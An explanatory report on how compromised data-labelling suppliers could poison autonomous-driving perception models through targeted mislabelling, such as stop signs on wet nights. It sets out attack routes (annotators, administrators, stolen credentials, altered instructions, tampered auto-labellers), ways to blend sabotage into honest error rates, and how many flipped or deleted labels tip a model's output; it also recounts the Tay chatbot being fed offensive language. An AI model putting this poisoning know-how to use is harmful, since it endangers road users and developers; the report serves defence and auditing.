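# Compromised data labelling suppliers and targeted mislabelling in autonomous driving perception

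## How driving systems get their labels, and who makes them

Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems rely on perception models, neural networks that turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the scene around the vehicle. Developers, the companies that train and deploy these systems, teach the models largely by example. They collect recordings of real streets, and someone marks each pedestrian, vehicle or sign and records what it is. This record is called a label, or annotation. Many developers buy labels from labelling suppliers, outside firms that produce or check them with their own staff, subcontractors and software.

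Targeted mislabelling is the deliberate corruption of labels for one kind of object under one condition, while the rest stay correct. An employee of a labelling supplier, or an intruder in its systems, might relabel the stop signs in footage from wet nights, hoping that the finished model will miss them in those conditions and otherwise behave normally. Nobody has publicly documented a deliberate case in a production driving system. The concern about vehicles on the road is an inference from laboratory experiments with corrupted labels and from evidence about how the labelling industry works.

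### What a perception model puts out, and how it learns

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the robotaxi company's system. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar input over time and outputs objects, semantic information (what things are), and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise the scene for later stages. Those stages predict where other road users will go and plan the car's own path. *OpenBox* (2025), a paper on automatic labelling, links the safety of the whole system to the accuracy of object detection, because prediction, planning and control all depend on detection.

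In supervised training, software compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to shrink the difference. A simplified version of the penalty for one object is

L = −log p(y) + λ · Σ |bᵢ − b̂ᵢ|

Here y is the class on the label and p(y) is the probability the model gave that class. The bᵢ are the numbers that define the labelled box, the b̂ᵢ are the model's estimates of them, and λ is a weighting the developer picks. If the label is "pedestrian", a model that gives that class a probability of 0.9 incurs a class penalty of about 0.1, while a model that gives it 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 2.3. Training repeats this comparison over a very large number of objects and adjusts the model's weights slightly each time.

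The formula uses only the label and the model's guess, so it pushes the model towards a wrong label exactly as it would towards a correct one. Detectors generally treat any place without a box as background, so deleting a box trains the model to find nothing there.

### One labelled frame

*nuScenes* (2019) introduced a public driving dataset of the same name, which researchers still use as a standard test. It consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the recording car carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars, and annotators labelled two frames per second, called keyframes. The survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports about 1.4 million boxes in 40,000 keyframes, or some 35 per keyframe.

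The invented frame below has far fewer entries than that, but they are of the same kinds. The car is waiting at a crossing. Distances are in metres from the car, with x pointing forward and y to the left.

| Track | Class | Centre (x, y, z) | Length, width, height | Heading | Visibility | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | pedestrian | 14.2, −2.9, 0.9 | 0.7, 0.6, 1.8 | 90° | about 40% (occluded) | walking |
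| 22 | truck | 10.0, −3.9, 1.5 | 7.0, 2.4, 3.0 | 0° | full | parked |
| 31 | car | 32.0, 3.6, 0.8 | 4.6, 1.9, 1.6 | 180° | full | moving |
| 40 | traffic cone | 18.5, −3.0, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0° | full | none |

Seven numbers define each box: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. *MoniRefer* (2025), a dataset from roadside sensors, uses the same seven parameters. Visibility and activity are attributes, which are extra facts about the object. In this example, the parked truck hides most of the pedestrian.

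The track number links the boxes drawn around one object over time. In the next keyframe, half a second later, track 17 might be at y = −2.2 with full visibility, because the pedestrian has stepped out from behind the truck. The two positions are 0.7 metres apart, which gives a walking speed of 1.4 metres per second. A displaced box or a swapped track number would therefore corrupt the speed as well as the position.

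*FrustumFormer* (2023) lists the ten classes in the nuScenes detection task, and none of them is a traffic sign. A developer who wants its cars to obey stop signs therefore has to order separate labels, often 2D boxes in the camera image, each with a class and a visibility note. Weather and lighting labels usually apply to a whole frame or clip rather than a single object. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on a driving model that writes out reasons for its actions, describes human labels for weather, lighting and road conditions alongside labels for traffic lights and signs. With such labels, a developer can find every stop sign on a wet night in a large archive. Someone who wanted to corrupt only those signs could use the labels the same way, although a person looking at the image can see the rain without them.

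### From footage to training set

The developer decides which footage to label. Developers collect far more than they can handle, so they look for the useful parts. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of labelling instructions in the car industry, reports that some teams manage to label only a fifth of what they collect. At Waymo, automated systems and rider feedback flag behaviour that needs work, and engineers extract the relevant recordings (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). NVIDIA's team used hand-written rules to find clips in which the car had to make a clear decision, such as stopping for a sign, and balanced the number of clips per scenario.

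The carmaker or the maker of the driving software sets the requirements for the written labelling instructions. An annotation specialist told Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, that clients' guidelines could run to 140 pages and that the supplier frequently revised them. A researcher in the same study described instructions that reached annotators incomplete or altered after passing through several firms. Even complete instructions leave some cases unclear. Interviewees had argued over whether a person on a scooter was a relevant pedestrian, and whether a construction worker was a pedestrian at all. Such disputes give a dishonest annotator an innocent explanation for some targeted mislabelling, though hardly for labelling a clearly visible stop sign as something else.

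Pre-labelling usually follows, in which a trained model draws provisional boxes and people correct them. Either the developer or the supplier may run this model, and anyone who can change its settings or output can affect many labels at once. For MoniRefer, a pretrained detector proposed the 3D boxes, and 17 trained annotators inspected and refined them over several rounds. How well such a review catches errors depends on how carefully the annotators look. An interviewee in Saeeda and colleagues' study reported that annotators over-trusted the pre-labelling tool and simply approved its labels.

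Review is a separate step, and its depth varies a lot. For *Alpamayo-R1*, a different annotator checked every human-made label, and experienced auditors then rechecked 10 to 20 per cent of them, selecting labels according to each annotator's performance. By contrast, a quality expert at a labelling supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that manual checks fell from 10 per cent of the work to 5 per cent under time pressure. Where the reviewers work for the supplier, the labels get no independent check unless the developer does one.

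The developer takes over again when the labels are delivered. It should be able to tell which version of the instructions each batch followed and who changed what, but record-keeping is uneven. One interviewee could not trace which version of the labels had caused which problem, and blamed version conflicts for destroying 15 per cent of a set of lidar labels.

Finally, the developer splits the data into a training part, a validation part for comparing versions of the model during development, and a test part for the final score. The official nuScenes split is 700 scenes for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The developer controls the split, but if one supplier labelled the entire batch, that supplier's labels are used both to train the model and to score it. A model that had learned to miss stop signs on wet nights could then score well on test scenes in which those signs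 carry the same false labels. This is an inference from how scoring works, and it fails if the developer has the test data labelled separately.

### Who does the work

Carmakers buy whole systems, such as perception sensors, from Tier-1 suppliers, which buy components and services from Tier-2 suppliers. Labelling often happens in the lower layers of this chain. The two papers by Saeeda and colleagues cover the whole chain. Between autumn 2024 and spring 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 people at four research institutes and at six companies based in the UK and two other European countries. Both papers use the same interviews, so they count as one body of evidence. The interviews are good evidence that a practice exists, but they don't reliably show how common it is.

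Interviewees described low-paid work with high turnover. Suppliers struggle to attract specialists, so they train general workers for each project and train replacements when those workers leave. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, similarly describes poorly paid labellers working on both chatbots and self-driving cars. Annotators frequently do not know what their labels are for. An engineer at a Tier-1 firm said annotators asked to be told, because they could then do the work better. Their ignorance offers little protection against sabotage, though, because anyone can recognise a stop sign.

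Some developers keep part of the work, or at least its supervision, in house. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance chips and software, advertised for a Production Annotation Engineer to support labelling for its mapping products and to fix problems in labels, guidelines and vendors' output. The advert shows that an internal team and outside suppliers work on the same labels, but it concerns maps and does not show how the company labels pedestrians or signs.

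The total number of labellers is hard to establish, partly because people move between projects and subcontractors. Labelling MoniRefer, a single research dataset, took 13 months, including writing descriptions of the objects. The reach of the finished product is easier to measure. Mobileye reported in its annual filing for 2025 that its chips were in more than 230 million vehicles and that it was working with over 50 carmakers. A fault in such a company's training data could spread much further than a fault at a single car brand.

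### Auto-labelling and end-to-end driving

One of two changes reducing hand labelling is auto-labelling, in which a model produces the labels and people check some or none of them. An auto-labeller works offline, so it can be far larger than any model that fits in a car, and it can use what happened later in the recording. Waymo uses auto-labellers to categorise selected data before it retrains its models. It also trains large "teacher" models and has smaller "student" models, which run in the vehicle, imitate them in a process called distillation.

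*Alpamayo-R1* gives the most detailed figures. Its labels are mostly short explanations of driving decisions, such as slowing because a pedestrian is about to cross, and only about 10 per cent of them need human verification. Large vision-language models, including GPT-5, wrote the rest. NVIDIA's researchers also had GPT-5 grade the automatic labels on a set of 2,000 samples, and its grades agreed with those of human graders 92 per cent of the time. The human-verified tenth is used for further training, for testing the automatic labels and for testing the driving model, so having fewer human labels does not make the system less dependent on them. A corrupted label in that tenth could do more damage than one among millions, because other labels and models are measured against it. An auto-labeller trained on corrupted labels could also copy the fault into new data without further action by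 the attacker. Both risks are inferred from the system's design, and the paper does not test either of them.

How far machines can replace annotators depends on the task. *AutoExpert* (2025) describes the usual method as hiring ordinary people to follow guidelines written by experts, and tests whether software can follow them instead. Given the guidelines and a few labelled images, the best system reached a mean average precision of 25.4 out of 100 for 3D boxes on nuScenes, up from 12.1. This measure combines how many objects a system finds with how many of its detections are right. The gain was large, but the score was still far too low for the system to replace human labels in mid-2025. An auto-labeller trained on a developer's own archive has a much easier task than one that starts from a handful of examples.

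The other change is end-to-end driving, in which one network maps sensor input directly to the path the car should take. Some of these networks keep a recognisable perception stage and others drop it, as *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) explains. A network without that stage can learn from recordings of where human drivers went, without hand-drawn boxes. *S4-Driver* (2025) does so from raw driving logs. On nuScenes, its planned path deviated from the human driver's by 0.38 metres on average, against 0.44 for GPT-Driver, an earlier method that needed human labels. *DriveZero* (2026) also does without the human driver's path. Its perception model learns by imitating several general-purpose vision models, and it learns to drive by trial and error (reinforcement learning). It scored 94.8 on the NAVSIM planning benchmark, level with the human driver.

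Benchmarks are some way from production, but several companies are moving towards end-to-end driving. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* recounts how Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar programme at the carmaker Rivian. Object labels are not obsolete, however. Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving because engineers cannot easily see how such a system reaches a decision. The company's model still produces explicit objects, which it uses to check planned paths, run simulations and evaluate the driving. Mobileye combines end-to-end networks with systems that have separate stages. NVIDIA's Alpamayo drives end to end but still learned partly from human labels. An attacker who could alter those labels might omit a stop sign from the list of reasons for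 braking without changing any bounding boxes.

The opportunity for targeted mislabelling varies by developer. It is greatest where people still label signs and road users in bulk, and smaller where a model learns from raw driving data. Even there, a developer needs a trustworthy record of where stop signs were to measure how often its cars miss them on wet nights.

### Poisoning, backdoors and slices

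Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. For example, someone might relabel a random tenth of all pedestrians as bicycles. The model would probably become somewhat worse at recognising pedestrians everywhere, and the developer would have a fair chance of noticing that in ordinary tests.

A backdoor is a learned fault that appears only when a chosen feature, the trigger, is present. In the textbook example, an attacker pastes a small yellow square onto some training images of stop signs and labels those images "speed limit". The trained model then classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign, while still classifying clean stop signs correctly.

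A slice is the set of objects of one class seen under one condition, such as stop signs on wet nights or cyclists at dusk. Datasets routinely include such conditions. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that nuImages, a companion to nuScenes with 93,000 labelled camera images, includes rain, snow and night-time. A slice can be a very small part of a dataset. The nuScenes validation scenes hold roughly 122,000 objects that count towards the score. If the score were simply the share of objects that a model finds, a model that missed every object in a slice of 300 would lose about a quarter of a percentage point.

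Targeted mislabelling is a form of data poisoning aimed at one subset of the data, such as footage shot in rain or darkness. It can work like a backdoor if the condition that defines the subset acts as the trigger. An annotator who can only return labels can't add a trigger such as a yellow square to the footage, but can use rain or darkness that is already there.

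## How a labelling supplier could be compromised

To corrupt the labels for stop signs on wet nights, an attacker has to control them at some point between the annotator's screen and the developer's download. Depending on the point, the attacker could control a few dozen labels or all of them. A hypothetical supplier has 200 annotators and ten reviewers, and one of its jobs includes 8,000 stop signs filmed on wet nights. Its software divides the work evenly among the annotators, with one annotator per sign, and the reviewers check a tenth of the labels.

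| Entry point | Signs within reach | What the attacker must know | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 40 | What the picture shows | Wrong labels under one account |
| Twenty colluding annotators | 800 | The wrong answer they agreed on | The same error in several accounts, plus messages or payments |
| One reviewer | 80 | What the picture shows | Approvals and changes under one account |
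| Team lead who assigns work | Up to 8,000, with accomplices | Which clips show wet nights | Assignment records |
| Administrator | 8,000 | How the database stores class and weather | Database logs, if the administrator cannot alter them |
| Stolen credentials | As many as the account's owner | The same as the owner | Logins from an unfamiliar place or device |
| Altered instructions | Up to 8,000, if annotators comply | How the guidelines are worded and who receives them | The text itself, and everyone who read it |
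| Edited delivery files | 8,000 | The file format and delivery schedule | A mismatch with the supplier's own database |
| Tampered auto-labelling model | 8,000 provisional labels, less those that people correct | How the model was trained or configured | A changed model file, and errors that recur when it runs again |

### Annotators, reviewers and team leads

An annotator needs no technical skill to label a rain-soaked stop sign as an advertising board, or to draw no box around it. But changing 40 of the 8,000 labels in a slice gives a flip rate (the share of labels changed) of only 0.5 per cent. The annotator also cannot ask for more wet-night footage, and probably does not know whether another supplier is labelling similar scenes or whether the batch is for training or testing.

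Twenty annotators acting together could reach a flip rate of 10 per cent, but each recruit is another person who might talk. *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* (2023), a Reuters report published in The Star, describes groups of Tesla employees who shared private footage on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. This was a breach of privacy, not mislabelling, but it suggests that a group of insiders can misuse driving data for years. It also suggests how such misuse can be exposed, since nine former employees told the reporters about it.

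One person with several accounts could mislabel as much data as a group, without needing accomplices. How hard it is to run several accounts depends on the supplier's checks, and reports about Scale AI, a large American labelling company, suggest these can be weak. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine into a Scale programme that helped train Google's AI systems. Internal documents described a flood of "spam" from contractors between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, incorrect information and text copied from ChatGPT. A former manager said that there were no background checks and that nobody verified the degrees clients had asked for. Some contractors Scale had caught returned using a VPN, which hides a user's location. A Scale spokesperson disputed the story and said the company had safeguards to remove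 spam before anything reached customers. The work was for language models, and neither the documents nor the former contractors described sabotage.

A reviewer who samples a tenth of the work sees only 80 of the 8,000 signs in this example, twice as many as an annotator. The greater risk is that a dishonest reviewer could approve wrong labels, such as those of an accomplice. A team lead may also decide who gets which clips, and could send most of the wet-night footage to a few chosen people. The former manager at Scale recalled that the team that assigned contributors once "dumped 800 spammers" into a single group. Nobody alleged a plot, but the episode shows that one allocation decision can let in a lot of bad work.

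### Administrators and stolen credentials

An administrator can change labels without looking at any images. If the data is tagged with weather and lighting, one database search finds the whole slice, and one command can change all 8,000 labels or a random tenth of them. The changed labels would still carry the names of the annotators who first drew them, unless the software records every later edit. A full edit history is of little use if the administrator can rewrite it.

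An outsider with an administrator's password would have the same reach. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, notes that stolen credentials can give an intruder write access to the files used to develop a model. They also make the intruder harder to detect, because the activity appears under a legitimate user's name.

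The clearest example of this kind of theft in 2026 is the breach of Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. On 27 March, the hacking group TeamPCP used a maintainer's stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of the library. They were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords, cloud keys and database credentials from the machines that ran them. According to court filings and the hackers' claims, the attackers then took about four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, a user database, interview recordings and identity documents. Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

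Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. The extortion gang Lapsus$ published samples of what it said was Mercor's data. The published accounts describe theft and extortion but do not mention altered labels, and they concern language models rather than driving. Still, a database credential that lets a thief copy records may also let the thief change them, depending on its permissions.

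The Next Web lists data selection criteria and labelling protocols among the secrets that may have leaked in the breach. An attacker who obtained such documents for a driving dataset would learn which classes the developer uses and which scenes it wants more of. ATLAS treats discovering a model's list of classes as a separate step in preparing a targeted attack. Everyone who works on the labelling job already has that list, because it is in the instructions.

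### Instructions, delivery files and auto-labelling models

Altered instructions can make honest annotators produce the wrong labels. Annotators would immediately question an instruction to label stop signs as advertising boards, but they might accept one to skip any sign whose face is blurred by glare or by water on the lens. That rule would leave many signs unlabelled in images from wet nights but almost none in daylight images. Reviewers following the same instructions would mark the omissions as correct.

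Reports about Tesla suggest how much an instruction to annotators can affect labelling. InsideEVs' *Tesla Autopilot Trainers Were Told To Ignore ‘No Turn On Red’ Signs* relays a Business Insider investigation based on interviews with 17 current and former Tesla employees who had labelled video. Some said the company had told them to ignore signs banning U-turns and right turns on a red light. One former worker, quoted in *Tesla Autopilot staff allegedly told to ignore road rules when training system* (2024), attributed this to a "driver-first mentality", meaning that the car should drive as a person would. If the workers are right, this was company policy given openly to in-house staff, not sabotage. But the instruction would have removed whole types of sign from the labelling work without any annotator making a mistake.

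An outsider might not need a password to change the labelling instructions. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, and some of the files were editable. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the journalists reviewed 85 documents running to thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's work on its chatbot Bard. Scale said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it managed. These files, too, concerned chatbots and speech, and nobody reported that an outsider had changed a manual or that the editable files included instructions still in use.

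An attacker could avoid the labelling platform by editing the files just before delivery. A short script could open the export, find the chosen slice and change the class on each sign. The script would have to keep the file valid and treat each track consistently, because a sign that changes class between frames would look odd to anyone who plays the clip. The supplier's database would still hold the correct labels, so comparing it with the delivered files would reveal the change, but only if somebody keeps both copies and has a reason to check them. This is one argument for signed delivery records.

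A tampered auto-labelling model introduces errors earlier in the process, by proposing wrong boxes or leaving boxes out. How many errors remain depends on how many the annotators correct. If the model misses all 8,000 signs and the annotators restore 90 per cent of them, 800 omissions remain, the same number that twenty colluding annotators could produce. The attacker needs more skill than a dishonest annotator, because the model has to fail on wet nights and perform well in other conditions. But the attacker may only need to change a setting. Raising the detector's confidence threshold for drawing a box would remove faint, rain-blurred signs first, and a colleague who noticed the change could mistake it for an attempt to reduce false detections.

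Ordinary security measures work better against some of these routes than others. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council think tank, argues that existing practices can handle many risks to AI data, but that access controls and encryption do not adequately deal with poisoning. The point about poisoning clearly holds for annotators and reviewers, whose jobs require them to change labels. It is less convincing for a thief using an administrator's password or someone editing an export, because tighter permissions could stop both.

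### Sabotage, fraud and honest mistakes

A careless annotator makes errors unintentionally, a fraudulent one wants to be paid for as little effort as possible, and a saboteur wants the finished model to make one particular error. In principle, carelessness would produce many kinds of error. A fraudulent annotator would do whatever is quickest, such as approving every provisional box. A saboteur would give the same wrong label throughout one slice of the data and do good work everywhere else.

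Honest mistakes and deliberate mislabelling overlap on wet-night stop signs because those signs are hard to see. Honest annotators will miss more stop signs on wet nights than in daylight, and leaving out the box is both the most natural mistake and a useful attack. Annotators also make honest errors when they don't know the local road rules. Tesla's annotators could face footage from several countries in one session and had to know the rules for each.

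Suppose that honest annotators in the invented workforce miss 8 per cent of the wet-night signs. Each has 40 to label, so the average annotator misses about three. If the misses are independent, the chance that an honest annotator misses six or more is

P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(40, k) · 0.08ᵏ · 0.92⁴⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.10

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 5. About 19 of the 200 annotators would do that badly by chance alone. A saboteur who would normally miss three signs could leave out three more and be lost among them.

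Staying hidden in this way limits the damage, however. One annotator adds three extra omissions among 8,000 signs, and even twenty people doing the same would add only 60, or 0.75 per cent of the slice. An annotator who deletes all 40 boxes does more damage but stands out immediately to anyone who checks that slice.

An administrator does not face this trade-off. Deleting 800 boxes, four from each annotator, would raise the miss rate from 8 to 18 per cent without making any one annotator look unusual. Comparing annotators with one another would not reveal the deletions, but comparing the whole slice with an independent set of labels could. A compromise higher up in the supplier is therefore more serious, even though annotators are far more numerous and easier to recruit.

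Detailed monitoring would help to establish who entered a label, and some annotators already work under it. OECD's *Tesla AI Surveillance Sparks Labor Rights Concerns Among Autopilot Data Workers* (2024) describes software at Tesla's site in Buffalo that tracked keystrokes, eye movements and audio. Such records can themselves become a target. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the material exposed in the Mercor breach included screenshots of contractors' computers. Monitoring also invades workers' privacy, and it cannot show whether a wrong label was deliberate, because the keystrokes are identical either way. Better evidence of intent would be a record that someone had searched for images of stop signs on wet nights when their job did not require it, or a message agreeing on the wrong label.

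Suppliers may also misjudge their own staff. Scale's exposed files included spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating" and other spreadsheets that named people who had been "mistakenly banned". A supplier that struggles to identify ordinary cheating would probably find targeted sabotage even harder to detect, because a saboteur does most of the job well.

### Possible motives

There is no confirmed case of targeted mislabelling, so the motives for it can only be inferred from how people in the industry behave for other reasons. Money is the best-supported motive. If Inc.'s account is accurate, many of Scale's contractors knowingly submitted worthless work for their normal pay. Taking a bribe to introduce a particular error goes further, and the reports contain no example of it. Low pay might make bribes cheap. Scale's exposed documents could also have helped someone recruit contractors,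 since they listed contractors' personal email addresses and, in some files, their pay disputes.

Reports of grievances among data workers are easy to find. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes a Nigerian worker on the platform Mindrift who spent nearly three months on tests and waited another month for tasks. The company later blocked her account for breaking a rule it would not name, with about $140 still unpaid. A Kenyan who trained recruits for several platforms said that most received nothing for work in their first month. The investigation describes workers quitting, a lawsuit against the outsourcing firm Samasource and its client Meta, and the founding of a Data Labelers Association in Kenya, but no sabotage. Workers who lose their accounts also lose access to the labels, so the greater risk would come from angry workers who are still employed.

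There is less evidence about coercion. In the same investigation, workers said they lived in fear of dismissal, but they did not report outsiders using threats to make them falsify labels.

A common worry about foreign suppliers is that a government could direct them, and the history of Toloka, Mindrift's parent company, shows why. Toloka used to belong to the Russian technology group Yandex. In 2024 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Toloka had provided training data for the Russian government's surveillance technology. Toloka has since become part of Nebius, a Netherlands-based group split off from Yandex. This establishes that a labelling company can serve a government while also working for foreign customers, but it is not evidence that a government ordered the company to corrupt a customer's labels.

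Customers react to changes of ownership even when no foreign state is involved. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, reported that OpenAI was ending its work with Scale days after Meta had invested billions of dollars in the company and hired its founder. However, Ticong writes that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months, so the deal may not have prompted the decision. A competitor's stake also raises a concern other than sabotage, since a rival might gain more from seeing a customer's data than from corrupting it.

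### Whether it has ever happened

According to ATLAS entry AML.T0010.002, on attacks through data, private datasets often require outside labelling services, and an attacker could corrupt such a dataset by "modifying the labels being generated by the labeling service".

The catalogue marks this entry "Realized", its term for techniques that have moved beyond feasibility and demonstration. An unofficial copy, insidejob's *Data*, explains the mark as meaning that the technique "has been observed in real-world attacks on AI systems". The mark covers the whole entry, which also includes tampering with public datasets and hiding ordinary malware in data, so it doesn't show that anyone has attacked a labelling service.

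Two of the real incidents linked to the entry show how broad it is. In one, someone uploaded altered ransomware samples to a platform that security companies used as a source of training data, and several of the companies began to classify the files as ransomware even though most would not run. In the other, Twitter users fed offensive language to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it repeated the language to others. Both attacks corrupted training data through a channel open to outsiders. Neither compromised a labelling supplier, but they show that people will poison a system's data when they have easy access to it.

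The closest match to the stop-sign scenario is a fictional training exercise, Nexus SecOps' *AI Model Poisoning at Scale*, in which an invented state-backed group compromises an invented labelling contractor, LabelForce. The resulting perception model passes validation with 99.2 per cent accuracy, goes into 14,000 test vehicles and could cause them to ignore stop signs. These figures are part of the story and are not evidence, although their precision makes the exercise read like an incident report.

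The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for data theft. Extortionists have to tell a victim what they have taken to get paid, and much of the Mercor breach became public this way. Someone who altered labels would have strong reason to hide it, and a developer who found the altered labels might blame poor work. Attacks may therefore have gone undetected, but there is no basis for estimating how many.

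### Easier ways to attack a car

Probably few attackers would choose this route, because easier ones exist. Someone who wants cars to miss a particular stop sign can cover it or take it down in a few minutes, without any knowledge of machine learning. An insider at the developer could change the model or its training data directly. An attacker who corrupts a supplier's labels has to get into the right project, then wait while the developer trains, tests and releases a model. The attacker may never learn whether the labels were used, and cannot choose which car fails or who is in it.

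The Mercor breach fits this view. The attackers got into a major data supplier, took what they could sell and demanded money. TeamPCP had openly said it wanted to work with ransomware and extortion groups. For such criminals, altering labels would mean more work and a long wait with no obvious way to get paid. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence about attackers who want to cause damage and do not need the money.

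Unlike covering a sign, corrupting the labels could cause the same fault in every vehicle running the model, in many cities at once, without anyone going near a road. The fault could also look like an ordinary weakness in bad weather. These advantages matter mainly to someone who wants to harm a developer's whole fleet or its reputation and can wait, such as a hostile state or an unscrupulous competitor. No public evidence shows that either has tried.

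The sceptical argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat supplier sabotage as a likely cause of any given failure, but a weaker reason not to audit labels, because a badly run supplier can omit the same stop sign labels without any attacker being involved.

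## Stop signs on wet nights: how a few wrong labels change what a model learns

The harm a saboteur does depends on how many labels in the slice are wrong and whether the model can detect what sets the slice apart. A hypothetical training set, separate from the supplier's job described above, contains 1,000,000 labelled objects. Of these, 20,000 are stop signs, and 1,000 of those stop signs appear in footage from wet nights. A saboteur relabels 600 of the wet-night signs as speed-limit signs and leaves every other label correct.

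The 600 labels make up 0.06 per cent of the dataset, 3 per cent of the stop signs and 60 per cent of the slice. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would think the dataset was almost perfect. The images are unchanged, so this is a label-only attack. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such attacks from those that alter only the images or both images and labels.

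### Why the answer changes at one half

When a model learns classes, training minimises the first term of the loss given earlier, −log p(y), which is called cross-entropy. Suppose the model can recognise a stop sign on a wet night, but the saboteur chose the 600 at random, so nothing in the images separates them from the other 400. The best the model can do is give all 1,000 signs the same probability q of being a stop sign and 1 − q of being a speed-limit sign. If r is the flip rate, its average penalty on the slice is

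L(q) = −(1 − r) · log q − r · log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −(1 − r)/q + r/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 1 − r. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the labels. With r = 0.6, the lowest average penalty is 0.67, at probabilities of 0.4 for "stop" and 0.6 for "speed limit". A model that stayed 99 per cent sure of "stop" would be right about the signs but incur an average penalty of 2.77, so training would push it away from the correct answer.

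If the software acts on the most likely class, its answer changes once r passes one half. In this ideal case, the model still answers correctly with 499 wrong labels, though with less confidence, but misreads every stop sign on a wet night with 501. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for two classes. If a model's answer for a subgroup depends only on that subgroup's labels, flipping more than half of them makes the model wrong on the whole subgroup.

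The tipping point is one half only if all the wrong labels name the same class. If the saboteur had split the 600 evenly among five other classes, each would have 120 labels and "stop" would still be the most common label, with 400. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) puts the tipping point at s/(s + 1) for errors spread over s classes, which is five sixths when s is five. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) proves that errors spread evenly over all the wrong classes make a model less certain without moving the boundaries between its answers, as long as enough correct labels remain. Random errors by careless annotators therefore do much less harm than the same number of errors that all name one class.

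### Whether the model can see the condition

With exactly the same labels, the attack fails if the model cannot tell wet nights from other conditions. Such a model treats all 20,000 stop signs alike. Only 3 per cent of their labels are flipped, so it learns a probability of 0.97 for "stop" and gives the right answer in all conditions, including wet nights.

Suppose the saboteur had instead relabelled 60 per cent of the stop signs filmed on Tuesdays. The model could not learn this rule, because nothing in an image shows that it is Tuesday. A wet night is much easier to recognise, from the dark sky, the glare and the headlights reflected in the road. *Distributional Generalization* (Nakkiran and Bansal, 2020) defines a condition as distinguishable if the same kind of model, trained on the same amount of data to recognise that condition, succeeds on new images.

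Because the slice is rare, the model has to recognise it quite precisely for the attack to work. Suppose it picks up 90 per cent of the wet-night stop signs and mistakes 1 per cent of the other 19,000 for wet-night ones. The group it treats as "wet night" contains 900 real members, 540 of them relabelled, and 190 correctly labelled outsiders. The flip rate in this group is 540/1,090, or 49.5 per cent, so the model still outputs "stop". If it makes half as many false matches, the rate rises to 54 per cent and the output changes, for the 95 outsiders as well as for the wet-night signs. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that unless the target group is separable from the rest of the data, the damage spreads to other examples and the attack becomes easier to notice.

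Gupta and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Flipping labels did the most damage in a table of personal records that listed the subgroup's features outright, and the least in photographs of faces, where the model had to infer features such as age or hair colour. The researchers propose that the visibility of these features explains the difference, but the datasets and models also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

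Visibility may also explain why two studies seem to disagree about how the target's size affects poisoning. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) reports that label flipping works well on small clusters and weakens as they grow, whereas Gupta and colleagues found the smallest subgroups hard to poison. The first result comes from simple models and clusters of similar examples, while the second comes from groups defined by human descriptions, whose members a network may represent quite differently from one another. A thousand stop signs on wet nights would probably fall somewhere between these two kinds of group.

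### Deleted boxes

The saboteur could delete the 600 boxes instead of changing their class. Detectors learn to treat unlabelled places as background, so the calculation is the same, with "background" in place of "speed limit". The detector's score for a wet-night stop sign falls towards 1 − r, or 0.4. The software then discards the box if its score is below a set threshold.

Ultralytics, which makes the widely used YOLO detectors, sets this threshold to 0.25 by default. A score of 0.4 is above it, so the detector still reports the sign. It stops reporting the sign only when 1 − r falls below 0.25, which takes 751 deletions out of 1,000. Deleting boxes would then require 250 more corrupted labels than swapping the class.

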